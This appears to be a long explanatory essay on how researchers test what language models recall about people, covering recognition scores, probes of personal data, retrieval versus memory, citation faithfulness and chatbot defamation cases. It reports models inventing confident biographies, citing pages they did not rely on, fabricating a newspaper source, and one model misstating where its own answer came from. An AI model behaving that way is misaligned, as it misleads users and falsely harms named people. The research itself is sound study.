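Most AI companies don't publish their training text, so outsiders can't count how often a name appears in it. Li and Shi instead measured how models respond when asked about a name. For their score, NameRank, they asked 36 models one open question about each of 4,685 people and things in 54 groups. The study didn't cover answers based on search. For Orrick, the question would be "Tell me what you know about Tilda Orrick, who is a literary translator", with an instruction to answer "unknown" if the model didn't recognise her.

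Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers against a reference text about each person or thing, and gave credit only for specific facts that the answering model couldn't have guessed. "Orrick brings foreign literature to new readers" would earn nothing, while the title of a novel she translated would count. The judge could use anything it knew to reject a claim, but it could credit a claim only after positively verifying it. The score is the share of models that earned credit:

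NameRank(*e*) = (1/36) × Σ rec(*m*, *e*)

Here rec(*m*, *e*) is 1 if model *m* earned credit for its answer about *e* and 0 if it didn't, and the sum runs over all 36 models. A score of 0.12 means about four of the 36 recognised the name.

As a baseline, Li and Shi made up researchers, founders and medallists, checked that the names matched no one on the web, and ran the same procedure on them. These invented people scored at most 0.02. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title makes the contents easier to guess.

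The scores for real people and things were very uneven. Li and Shi also had a second judge, GPT-5.1, grade a sample of the answers:

| Group | Full study | Sample, same judge | Sample, GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named AI methods | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
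| Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| People credited in GPT-5's system card | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Both judges rank the groups in the same order, but the stricter one gives researchers less than half the score that the other does. The results are solid evidence that these models recognise researchers much better than medallists and much less well than named methods, but they don't show that a model has a 40% chance of recognising a typical researcher.

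Li and Shi argue that models recognise people through named things that others write about, and that a credential adds little on its own. They compared 10 makers with their creations, and the creation scored higher in 7 pairs. Simon Willison scored 0.83 and his data tool Datasette 1.00, while Jiayi Weng scored 0.22 and his software library Tianshou 0.78. Li and Shi also tested every medallist from China's 2009 informatics olympiad. Gold medallists averaged 0.10, silver 0.03 and bronze 0.02, and the ones who stood out had later become known for other work. Bojie Li himself is among the best-recognised bronze medallists, at 0.22.

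By this reasoning, Orrick's prize will add less to what models store about her than a novel she translated, provided people discuss the novel by title and mention her as the translator. However, the evidence is observational. Olympiad medallists are often young when they win, and many go into careers that leave little public text, so comparing them with researchers partly means comparing people who don't publish for a living with people who do.

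Across 258 news events, recognition rose from 0.61 for the tenth of events with the fewest Wikipedia views to 0.95 for the tenth with the most. The height of the peak in views mattered much more than how long interest lasted. Li and Shi think this is because people write most of the documents that mention an event during the peak. They counted views rather than documents, so this explanation is a guess, though it fits the experiments on repetition.

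### Recognising a person and storing a claim

A high NameRank doesn't show that a model has stored any particular claim, because one creditable fact is enough to count as recognition. Olmo 3's biography of Willison would count under these rules because it connected him with Datasette, even though it also wrongly called him a co-founder of Cohere. A model that has stored nothing about Orrick's prize could still earn full credit by naming a novel she translated.

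A low score doesn't rule out a stored claim either. The model might not mention the prize when asked an open question, yet still complete the sentence "In 2025, the translation prize went to Tilda". The question also tells the model her profession, which a stranger asking about her might not mention.

Recognition also doesn't show when a name entered the training text. Li and Shi tested models on the people named in the technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Models with an earlier training cut-off recognised 1% of them on average, and models with a later one recognised 12%. Between the same two sets of models, scores for well-established people rose by 35 percentage points, because newer models are better in general. Li and Shi subtract this rise from the 11-point rise for the people in the report and conclude that the report gave them no boost. The subtraction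 somewhat understates the change for people who started near zero, for whom going from 1% to 12% is a large increase. The evidence is clearer for the people named in GPT-5's system card, whose recognition went from 5% to 4%. Being on a long list in a famous document seems not to have helped models recognise them.

### Scoring a true fact against false ones

Staufer's WikiMem is a dataset and method for testing a model on single facts. Each fact consists of a person, a property and a value, such as Tilda Orrick, occupation and translator. The tester puts the true value and 100 false ones into the same sentence ("Tilda Orrick's occupation is translator", "Tilda Orrick's occupation is carpenter") and measures the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each version. The NLL is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability.

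Raw scores would favour common occupations whoever the person was. Staufer therefore compares the named person with a generic one ("This person's occupation is translator"). A second correction uses scrambled versions of the name, to allow for what its look alone suggests. The score for person *h* and value *v* is:

*s*(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(generic, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − α × average of [NLL(generic, *v*) − NLL(scrambled, *v*)]

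If a true value ranks first, the model passes for that sentence. Staufer tested up to eleven phrasings of five properties for 200 people with Wikidata entries. Llama 3.1 8B passed on 38.8% of the phrasings for the well-known half and 22.4% for the less known half. If a fact counts when at least one phrasing succeeds, the figure for the well-known people rises above 80%. A regulator checking whether personal data can be extracted might prefer this lenient count, but the strict one is better for finding out what a chatbot will usually answer.

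The formula has an odd property. Staufer sets α to 1, and the generic person then cancels out:

*s*(*h*, *v*) = average NLL(scrambled, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)

So the score compares Jane Doe with "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". The reversed parts no longer look like a woman's first name or an English surname, so the score can still include what "Jane" suggests about sex and "Doe" about language, and these clues can be mistaken for memory. The pass rate for sex was low, perhaps because of how the models handle it or how the candidate values represent it, but the problem could still affect citizenship and language.

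### What GPT-4o got right about ordinary people

Chat services don't let outsiders measure the probability a model assigns to a given sentence, so Staufer and Morehouse adapted the method for their audit tool, LMP2, by having the model complete fragments. The model receives a fragment such as "Tilda Orrick's occupation is tr" and an instruction to correct the last word. The letters "tr" come from the true answer, and the tool repeats the request with 20 random pairs of letters. It tries all 21 pairs in five phrasings, which makes 105 requests for each fact. LMP2 then ranks the completions by how often they came up and the probability the model assigned them, using the generic person as a baseline.

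The test first covered 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Most of the eight models gave more consistent answers about the famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 got the famous people's dates of birth right over 80% of the time. Full dates of birth are very hard to guess, even when the first two characters are given, which suggests the models had memorized them.

Then 303 residents of the European Union tried LMP2 on themselves with GPT-4o, now an old model. Each person picked three features from a list of 50. GPT-4o's top answer was correct in 45% of all cases, and in at least 60% of cases for 11 of the features. Fewer than ten people tested two of those 11. For one of the two, the number of people the participant had killed, GPT-4o was right for seven out of eight participants, presumably because it answered zero.

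A selection of the other results shows what kind of feature it got right:

| Feature | Top answer correct | Participant had seen it or put it online |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 72% | 33% |
| Occupation | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 0% | 19% |

### Memory, or what the name suggests

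GPT-4o got only two out of 30 occupations right. If it had stored pages about these people, it should have done well, because occupation is on every professional profile and most of the participants had seen theirs online or put it there. It did do well on features with only a few common values, and several of those features can be guessed from a name. Someone called Joana Ferreira, for example, is probably a woman and probably speaks Portuguese.

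The participants' own views of their names support this. When they thought people could infer their national or cultural background from their name, 50.3% of the answers were correct, compared with 28.4% otherwise. Answers about people with rare names were no more accurate than answers about people with common ones (45.6% against 50.0%), although a rare name should help a model keep stored facts apart.

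Staufer and Morehouse think that inference doesn't fully explain the results. Accuracy was 60.8% for features that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest, a difference that memory would produce. But the two groups contain different features. Sex, the easiest to infer, makes up about a fifth of the first group.

They also point out that GPT-4o was often right about less common traits, such as blue eyes, where a model that always answered "brown" would have been wrong. This isn't good evidence, because the probe contains the first two letters of the answer. The random pairs always include a vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" can appear only when they come from the participant's true eye colour. A model that receives "eye colour is bl" can answer "blue" without knowing anything about the person. The generic baseline should remove some of this advantage, since the probes about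 "this person" include the same letters, but the ranking gives most weight to how often an answer comes up.

To settle much of this, the researchers could run the same probes, including the two letters, with an invented name of the same sex and national origin as each participant's. If "blue" came up as often for the invented Ana Ferreira as for the real Joana, the answer would not depend on stored facts about Joana. The audit's invented names had no true values attached, so it could use them to measure how consistent the answers were, but not how often the hints alone would produce a correct one.

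Until someone runs that comparison, the 11 features are better evidence of what GPT-4o can infer about ordinary Europeans than of what it has stored about them, though a person whose sexual orientation it gets right may be troubled either way.

### When a guess looks like memory

Models often guess, even when they have the option to decline. In Li and Shi's study, 84,518 answers earned credit, and another 43,831 earned none but were something other than "unknown". If these counts cover the main set of 4,685 names and 36 models, the models gave an answer in about half of the cases where they failed to show that they recognised the name. Some of these answers were vague rather than false. Guessing may well be more common in ordinary use, because every question in the study came with an instruction to reply "unknown", which users hardly ever include.

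Some models often declined to answer, while others never declined and produced a confident biography for every name. Ministral 8B, a small model from Mistral, showed almost no confidence in any answer about Staufer and Morehouse's invented people. The two suggest that this low confidence may be a deliberate safeguard.

Asking a question several times can expose some guesses, because a guess may change while a stored fact should stay the same. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. But this test fails when a model makes the same guess each time. Many of the models in Staufer and Morehouse's audit kept answering "ambidextrous" when asked which hand someone writes with, and "+1" when asked for a phone number. LMP2 counts such consistency as confidence. For questions about which websites a person has an account on, the models' average confidence was 0.57 and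 about 2% of their answers were correct.

Testers can use invented people to measure this kind of guessing, as long as they share the traits the model could be guessing from. Suppose a model with search switched off says in 70% of runs that Joana Ferreira translates from Portuguese. It might say the same of ten invented translators called Orrick in only 5% of runs, so it would seem to have stored a fact about her. But it might also say it of ten invented translators with Portuguese names in 68% of runs, which would suggest that it was guessing from her name.

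## Telling retrieval from stored belief

To find out what a model has stored, researchers switch off its web search. Most people leave search on, so a sentence such as "Orrick won a translation prize in 2025" could come from a page the model just fetched, from its weights, or from both. The wording doesn't show which. Orrick may notice the difference only when she corrects something on her website and the chatbot's answers don't change.

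Comparing an answer with its cited sources doesn't show whether the model drew on those sources or on memory. When Vykopal and colleagues forced GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat to search, the cited pages supported between 74% and 86% of the factual statements in the answers. But many of the questions were about widely discussed subjects such as climate change and the war in Ukraine, so a model could have written much of its answer from memory and attached pages that happened to agree.

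### Switching search off

The easiest test is to ask the same questions with search on and off. If the chatbot still says the person won the prize when search is off, it is either drawing on a stored association or guessing. Control claims that were never published show how much guessing to expect.

The test assumes that only search changes. A chatbot without search may also run under different instructions from the company and may be more likely to reply that it can't check. A low rate with search off could then reflect caution rather than a lack of stored belief. It could also mean that the chatbot has stored an association that a different wording of the question would have triggered.

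Suppose the chatbot asserts the claim in 40% of runs without search and 70% of runs with it. Search has added 30 points. It's tempting to conclude that retrieval can supply the claim in only 30% of runs, but this leaves out the runs in which both routes would have worked. Call the memory rate *m* and the retrieval rate *r*. If either route is enough, and the two act independently, the claim is missing only when both fail:

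0.70 = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − (1 − 0.40)(1 − *r*)

*r* = 1 − 0.30/0.60 = 0.50

Retrieval would therefore be enough in 50% of runs, made up of 20% where memory would also work and 30% where it would not. Only memory would work in another 20%, and neither route would work in the remaining 30%. If Orrick took her pages down, the rate would fall to 40%. If the company somehow erased the association from the weights and left the pages up, the rate would fall to 50%.

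In runs where the chatbot could answer from either memory or a page, it may mostly use the page. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) looked at questions that small open models could answer either from memory or from a supplied passage. A classifier applied to the models' internal states attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. If Orrick's chatbot behaved the same way, it would use a page in about 47% of all runs (the 30% plus 87.1% of the 20%) and its memory in about 23%.

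All of this assumes independence, which the two measured rates can't confirm. The retrieval rate equals the 30-point gain plus the overlap, which could be anywhere from 0 to 40 points. Retrieval alone might therefore suffice in 30% to 70% of runs.

The two routes are likely to be related, because a claim that appears on many pages is both easier to find by searching and more likely to have been learned in training. Suppose the 40% and 70% are averages over ten claims, five prominent and five obscure. Memory supplies the prominent claims in 80% of runs and the obscure ones never, which averages 40%. Retrieval alone would supply the prominent claims in 90% of runs and the obscure ones in 42%, which averages 66%. With search on, the combined rates are 98% and 42%, which averages 70%. Applying the formula to the 40% and 70% averages gives 50% for retrieval instead of the correct 66%. The routes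 are independent for each claim in this example, so the error comes entirely from pooling, and doing the calculation claim by claim avoids it.

Memory and a page may also reinforce each other. A model might doubt a claim on one obscure website and have only a faint association in memory, too weak to state, yet assert the claim when the two agree. No value of *r* would describe those runs, because neither route would be enough by itself.

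A chatbot that can search may not do so in every run. If it searches in 75% of runs and asserts the claim in 40% of the others, it must assert the claim in 80% of the runs with a search to reach 70% overall. The same formula then gives 67% for retrieval instead of 50%. The tester should record whether each run included a search.

### Models trained before the claim existed

A model with a 2024 training cut-off can't have stored a prize awarded in 2025, so its answers with search on show the effect of retrieval alone. In the 40/70 example, that rate could only be inferred. If about 50% of the older model's answers state that the person won the prize, treating stored belief and retrieval as independent seems reasonable. If 65% do, the two routes probably overlap more.

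This comparison assumes that the older model searches as well as the newer one and treats the results the same way. But models from different years differ in much more than their cut-offs. Li and Shi found that NameRank scores, which measure recall without search, rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 a year between generations of models, so they treat absolute scores as comparable only within a single run. A tester can partly correct for this with claims about Orrick from 2020, which both models could have learned in training. If the newer model does better on those as well, some of its lead on the prize is not due to the cut-off.

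A company's published cut-off may also be only approximate. Some claims can also be predicted before they become true. For example, a model trained on data that includes a prize's 2024 shortlist might correctly predict the winner. Choosing the marker claim by coin toss prevents such predictions, because no earlier text could indicate which claim the tester would publish.

### Removing the page or changing it

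A tester who controls the search results can leave everything else in place and take out one page. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines a score for this, where *d* is a document and *c* a claim in the answer:

score(*d*, *c*) = P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

The formula resembles the tracking effect, but it applies to one page among the search results rather than to publication on the web. Outsiders usually can't edit what a commercial search tool returns, but they can build their own tool and connect a model to it, as Chen and colleagues did to test planted results.

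A large score is good evidence that the page affected the answer. A score near zero has at least three possible explanations: the model ignored the page, one of Orrick's festival biographies supplied the same claim, or the model had already learned the claim in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a page about the programming library pandas, with a passage correctly stating that a certain command works in version 1. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage does not change the answer, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

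To see how serious this is, the researchers trained open models further on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then gave the models 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those texts and three from texts outside that training. Four standard scoring methods ranked the passages by their contribution to the answer. The rankings before and after the extra training agreed only moderately, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the researchers adapted the methods to predict which passages the model had trained on, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

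That second result is a little less damaging than it looks, because the passages were labeled by whether the model had trained on them, not by whether it used its memory. A model can train on a passage and still copy the answer from the page when it sees the passage again. But the result does show that a low score isn't enough to conclude that the model already knew the information.

*The Deterministic Horizon* holds that trust depends on whether the output would change if the cited document were unavailable. Trinh and colleagues think a score should also credit a page for supporting an answer that the model could have given without it. The first measure is more useful to someone in Orrick's position, who wants to know what will happen if she takes the page down. But a reader who wants to check the claim about the prize needs a supporting page whether or not it affected the answer.

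Changing a detail is usually more informative than removing the page. The tester could edit the saved copy of Orrick's page so that the prize is for a novel about eels. If the answers begin to mention eels, that detail came from the altered page, since no stored association could have supplied it. The edited copy should stay in the tester's own search tool, where nobody else will read it. However, an odd detail may lead the model to discount a page it would otherwise have relied on. If the real page named a different novel, the edit also conflicts with anything the model has stored, and models may handle conflicts differently from ordinary questions.

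### When memory and text conflict

In October 2026, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song tested three commercial models on short descriptions of ordinary people who had been given the names of 995 celebrities (*When the Text Is Silent*, 2026). Some descriptions contradicted the model's stored information about the celebrity, for example by giving an actor's name to a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others mentioned only something like a choir or a vegetable garden. The models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket and country using only the text, or answer that they couldn't determine them. As a control, the researchers gave the models the same texts with invented names.

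The table shows how many percentage points more often a model gave the celebrity's real details under the famous name than under the invented one:

| Text | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the model's memory | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Doesn't mention occupation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| Doesn't mention age | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| Doesn't mention country | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.8 |

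The models never relied on memory over a text that contradicted it, but one model used memory to fill gaps in the text. When it did, 98.6% of the labels were true of the celebrity, so a fact-checker would have approved nearly all of them. The effect was stronger for people with sustained public attention (30.7 points for occupation) than for those famous for a single month (7.3 points).

The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence than they seem. The texts described ordinary people, so a model could treat the plumber as a different person with the actor's name and keep everything it had stored about the actor. The instructions also told it to use only the text. A chatbot answering "Who is Tilda Orrick?" has no such instruction, and the pages it finds are presented as being about her. A harder test would use texts that are unmistakably about the celebrity but contain one false fact.

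If chatbots do follow contradicting pages over memory, though, the independence formula fails in another way. The formula works when memory only fills gaps. With retrieval at 50%, memory supplies the prize in 40% of the remaining half, and the total is 70% as before. Suppose instead that search returns the prize in 60% of runs, an old interview in which Orrick says she has never won anything in 15%, and nothing either way in 25%. If the model follows the pages when they mention the subject, it uses memory only in the last 25%. The total is 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, so the tester sees the same 40% from memory and 70% overall, but the retrieval rate is 60% instead of 50%.

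A model can also follow supplied text when it has no stored information on the subject. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports an August 2026 test in which Claude Opus 5 was asked for the colour code of an invented item. The model could choose one of three codes or abstain. It abstained every time when no message contained a code for the item, but it gave a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when that code appeared in a tool result, the kind of message that carries search results.

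In a later arrangement, Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in plain text. The model followed the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it, and in all 60 when the plain text did. A code therefore did not have to look retrieved for the model to follow it, so the earlier result may not mean that models give special weight to anything that looks retrieved. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code.

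In Bronder's replication, run four days after the first test with the same model name and settings, the result fell from 14 out of 24 to 7 out of 24. That 29-point fall is almost exactly the size of the gain from search in Orrick's example. It may have been chance, since two tests chosen afterwards gave *p*-values of 0.08 and 0.02. Still, a tester who ran one date with search on and the other with search off could have attributed the whole difference to search.

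### Looking inside open models

When a company publishes a model's weights, a tester can examine the model directly. For example, the tester can measure the probability that the model gives to "prize" after "In 2025, Orrick won a", with and without her page in the prompt. A high probability without the page suggests a stored association, provided that the model doesn't give "prize" the same probability after an invented translator's name. But that high probability doesn't show which source the model uses when the page is there. If adding the page raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.95, the model might be copying from the page or recalling the claim.

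Brink and colleagues trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity while it answered, whether it was reading a name from a passage or recalling it from memory. They built two kinds of example from Wikipedia. In the first, the passage contained a name that the model had failed to recall in three different prompts, so the model had to read it. In the second, the model had recalled the name and the researchers removed it from the passage, so the model had to remember it. On new examples, the classifiers scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

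Some of that score may come from the passages themselves, because a classifier that saw only their text scored 0.65 to 0.67. Accuracy also fell when the passage contained the right answer in an unrelated context, to 0.72 for the simpler classifier and 0.54, barely above chance, for a more complex one. Pages about real people often create this situation. For example, a festival programme might mention the translation prize next to another translator's name. A model could then answer from memory that Orrick won the prize, while the page in front of it names the prize but doesn't connect it to Orrick.

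The 87.1% figure for passages over memory comes from the same kind of classifier, so it has the same weaknesses. Each classifier works on one model, and the three models had 7 to 8 billion weights. A classifier also needs access to the model's internal activity, so an outsider can't use one on ChatGPT.

When a developer also publishes the training text, a tester can search it for Orrick's name. If the prize is there, the model could have learned about it but didn't necessarily do so. If the search doesn't find the prize, the tester may have missed a paraphrase or a page that gives only her surname. Even if the prize is confirmed to be absent, the model may have guessed it. A better method is to train matching models with and without a set of biographies, as Wei and colleagues did in their experiment on repetition, though nobody will do this with a commercial model to study one translator.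 Apart from chance, any difference between such models must come from the biographies.

### What a citation shows

A citation doesn't prove that a chatbot got its answer from the cited page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the page to produce it. A model that states Orrick's prize from memory and then links to her website has given a correct but unfaithful citation. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

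Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on smaller models with a control the original lacked. They gave a model a question and five passages, and it answered with a citation. They then copied four consecutive words of the answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

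For the basic model, Qwen2.5-7B, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions that other researchers had trained to search and answer correctly did no better overall, and one did slightly worse. The study could have detected a change of about seven points.

These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57%, because the original study used a much larger model and counted only the answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that the words reappear in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody has planted anything, because the model wrote them the first time. They also show how badly a missing control can mislead. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another statement, the model cited that passage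 in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the planted words. Without the control, planting the words would seem to have a large effect.

Even the controlled version doesn't quite prove that the new citations were unfaithful, because the four words added to the cartoon summary contain Ledger's name, and the model could have read the answer there the second time. The test does show that a few matching words can move a citation even when a better source is among the same five passages. The model might likewise cite an unrelated page that happened to repeat four words of an answer about Orrick.

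*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) provides more direct evidence from inside a model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared there. The activity at the point where the model wrote the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified the parts they had identified by 20%, the model added over 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers hardly changed.

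In this model, answering and citing are at least partly separate processes. The result covers one small model and short factual questions, and a commercial chatbot may attach its links by some other method. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a model's inputs and outputs can't reveal whether a citation is faithful. This is true of a single answer, but too pessimistic for an experiment. If a tester adds a mention of eels to Orrick's page and the answer then mentions eels, the output alone shows that the model used the page.

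### Asking the model where it learned something

A chatbot will usually answer the question "How do you know that?" If it has just searched, it can list the pages it fetched, since their addresses are in the conversation, but the list doesn't show which of them, if any, it used. For a stored association, it has no such list. Training changes the weights without recording which page caused each change, so "I learned this from her website" is probably a guess based on where such facts tend to appear.

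Li and Shi tested a simpler kind of self-knowledge. They showed models pairs of names, asked which name they recognised better, and combined the choices into a ranking. This ranking had a correlation of about 0.83 with the recognition scores Li and Shi had measured, but each model's choices matched how widely models in general recognised a name (about 0.6) far better than they matched its own record on the names it knew (about 0). Rankings from three companies' models agreed with one another more closely, at about 0.90, than any of them agreed with the measured scores.

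The models' answers seem to have reflected how famous each person was. The correlation of 0 may slightly exaggerate the problem, since it covers only names the model had information about, which leaves less variation to explain. Still, the models almost never preferred an invented name to one they had information about. A reply of "I know Tilda Orrick well" is therefore some evidence that she exists and has a public profile, but very weak evidence about what this particular model has stored.

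Wang and Song recorded a case in which a model got the source of its own answer wrong. Their text about someone named Sheryl Crow mentioned only her fondness for walking and her vegetable patch. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled her occupation as entertainment and gave as its reason that she "is identified as an entertainer". The model had presented a stored association as something it had read, and a user who saw only the explanation would have thought the label came from the text.

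### What would earn the word "belief"

Suppose a tester has ruled out retrieval and guessing, and a model still asserts Orrick's prize. It has a stored association. To call this a stored belief, we should ask for more than one successful answer. A reasonable standard is that the association also holds across different wordings, when someone challenges it, and in the conclusions the model draws from it. With search off, the test might look like this:

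| Requirement | Question | Answer that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | "Who won the translation prize in 2025?" | "Tilda Orrick." |
| Challenge | "Are you sure Orrick won? I doubt it." | "Yes, she won it in 2025." |
| Inference | "Could Orrick enter a contest for translators who have never won a prize?" | "No, because she won one in 2025." |

The tester should ask the same questions about a matched control claim, because a model that accepts whatever a question assumes would pass the inference test even for a prize that nobody has ever mentioned. The challenge should contain no evidence. If the user pastes in a jury statement that someone else won, changing the answer is reasonable and shouldn't count against the model.

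Experiments that implant facts in models show why the extra requirements matter. The small models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on one biography per person stored the text but could rarely answer questions about it, so they would fail the first requirement. Models trained on five differently worded biographies of each person would pass it, but their scores don't measure how they would respond when challenged or whether they could use a person's employer to work out something else.

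Trinh and colleagues also implanted knowledge by training, and counted it as learned only if the trained model answered a question correctly without any supporting text and the original model didn't. This rules out facts the model already had. But each question was multiple-choice, so a lucky guess could pass, and a single right answer can't show that the model would still answer correctly if the question were worded differently.

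Researchers use stricter or looser standards for "knowing" depending on what they need. Brink and colleagues counted a name as known if any of three prompts produced it, to be sure that the unknown names were really unknown. They also cite a "true-belief" framework in which a model knows a fact only if it reproduces it consistently. If Orrick's name came up in one prompt out of three, the model would know her by the first standard but not the second. Consistency isn't enough either, since a model can repeat the same guess every time, as many did when Staufer and Morehouse asked which hand people write with.

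The first argument against the word "belief" is that these tests measure output. Bronder points out that a model that repeats a false code may be doing the task competently, since nothing in its input shows that the code is wrong. Incentives can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. When Wang and Song added a sentence promising a bonus for every specific label, GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to supply celebrities' remembered occupations rose from 17.0 to 29.3 points. A repeat rate therefore reflects a model's readiness to answer as well as what it has stored.

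A model can also write in almost any voice. It mentions the prize in a profile of Orrick, but may deny that she deserved or even won it when asked for a speech by a jealous rival. People can do this too, but we usually assume that a person has a settled view of their own. It's less clear that a model does, and there is some reason for doubt because models' reports about themselves match their measured knowledge poorly.

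The three requirements are still useful. An association that survives rewording, pressure and inference is likely to be harder to correct than one that appears in a single phrasing, and Orrick would want to know which kind she is dealing with. The term "robust stored association" would describe the first kind without suggesting anything about the model's inner life. "Belief" is shorter and convenient if the reader knows the definition, but outside a technical discussion it can easily mislead, because it suggests a conclusion reached by considering evidence. A newspaper that wrote "ChatGPT believes Orrick won a prize" would imply that the model had assessed the claim, when it may only have been trained on several copies of a biography she wrote herself.

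## False accusations, mistaken identity and defamation law

When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, who that person can ask to correct it depends on where the accusation came from. The chatbot may have repeated a false claim from a web page, used an accurate page but confused the person with someone else or mistaken their role, or made an accusation that appears on no page.

In the simplest case, a chatbot repeats a false claim from a web page. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, include the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya among their examples of errors about people. Many web pages make that claim, so a chatbot that repeats it may be reproducing its sources accurately. Magnussen and Böhme think a benchmark should count only the inaccuracies that a model introduces itself. Such a benchmark would not count chatbots'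 repetition of Germain's hot-dog ranking as an error. A person falsely accused on a web page can at least ask the page's author to take it down.

### True pages, wrong person

In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, as a confessed child abuser, a con man who defrauded widows and an escapee from a psychiatric institution. It also gave out his address and phone number. All the crimes came from cases he had covered as a court reporter. Microsoft responded with a filter that stopped Copilot from using his name.

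A court reporter's name probably appears next to crimes more often than most criminals' names do. A model could store the connection between Bernklau and the crimes without storing which part he played in them. But Copilot also searches the web, so it may instead have confused the roles while summarising his articles. Magnussen and Böhme collected other cases in which a model kept the people and changed how they were connected:

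| Person | What happened | What a model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood, later an Australian mayor | He exposed a bribery scandal | He was convicted in it |
| Clyde Vanel, a New York legislator | He called for another politician to resign over sexual harassment | He was accused of it himself |
| Celina Euchner | She interviewed the rapper Kontra K | She is married to him |
| Mark Walters, a radio host | He received an award from a gun-rights foundation | He was its treasurer |

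In a namesake error, a chatbot takes a true claim about one person and applies it to another person with the same name. One model gave the actor Michael Jordan the birthplace of the athlete. Another merged two senators called Grundy into one, who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Most readers would notice that the second term is dated a century before the first. But suppose a dentist named Tilda Orrick lost her licence for fraud, and a chatbot reported this about a translator of the same name. Readers would see no such contradiction. Every part of the answer could link to a true page, and a fact-checker who looked up the fraud would find that a Tilda Orrick had committed it.

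The usual tracking test, which compares answers with and without a page that makes the claim, can miss these errors. No page claims that Bernklau abused anyone, so there is no such page to remove. The tester should instead remove his true articles from a private search tool and check whether the accusation disappears. If it does, the articles caused it, but taking them off the web would be a bad remedy because they are his life's work.

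### Accusations that no page makes

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, is suing Google over its AI Overviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in late May 2025 an Overview described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia". He alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. That claim should be easy to check, because Wikipedia keeps dated copies of every earlier version of its articles.

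The false claim about a life sentence may still have come from an accurate page. In the story behind *Black Bird*, Keene befriends a suspected serial killer in prison to get information for the FBI, and that man is serving a life sentence. If Google's system attributed the man's sentence to Keene, the case resembles Bernklau's, except that it also involves a false citation.

Chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist. In an example from Magnussen and Böhme, a model falsely described the law professor Jonathan Turley as accused of sexual harassment and cited a made-up *Washington Post* article. Turley could not have asked the newspaper for a correction, so only the company that runs the chatbot can stop an accusation like this, which appears on no web page.

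### Why flattering errors are harmful too

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a hospital that Orrick is a certified medical interpreter. The hospital hires her, and a patient misunderstands the dose of a drug. The error raised Orrick's reputation and got her a job, but it harmed the patient and any certified interpreter who would otherwise have got the work. Similarly, voters may choose a candidate because of a military record that a chatbot invented, and clients may trust an adviser because of a qualification he or she never earned.

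The person named is usually best placed to spot a false credential but may have little reason to report it. Monperrus published the awards that models had wrongly given him, but someone looking for work might keep quiet. Magnussen and Böhme found very few documented errors about people, and many of those had led to a legal complaint or a complaint to the company. People seldom complain about flattering errors, so these are probably more common than such collections suggest.

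A false credential can also hurt the person it is attributed to. An employer who reads in a chatbot's answer that an applicant has a degree, then finds that they don't, may assume the applicant made it up. If the applicant did claim the degree on a website, the employer is right, and the chatbot has repeated the applicant's own false claim. A test can distinguish these cases by recording whether the credential was on any web page and who wrote that page.

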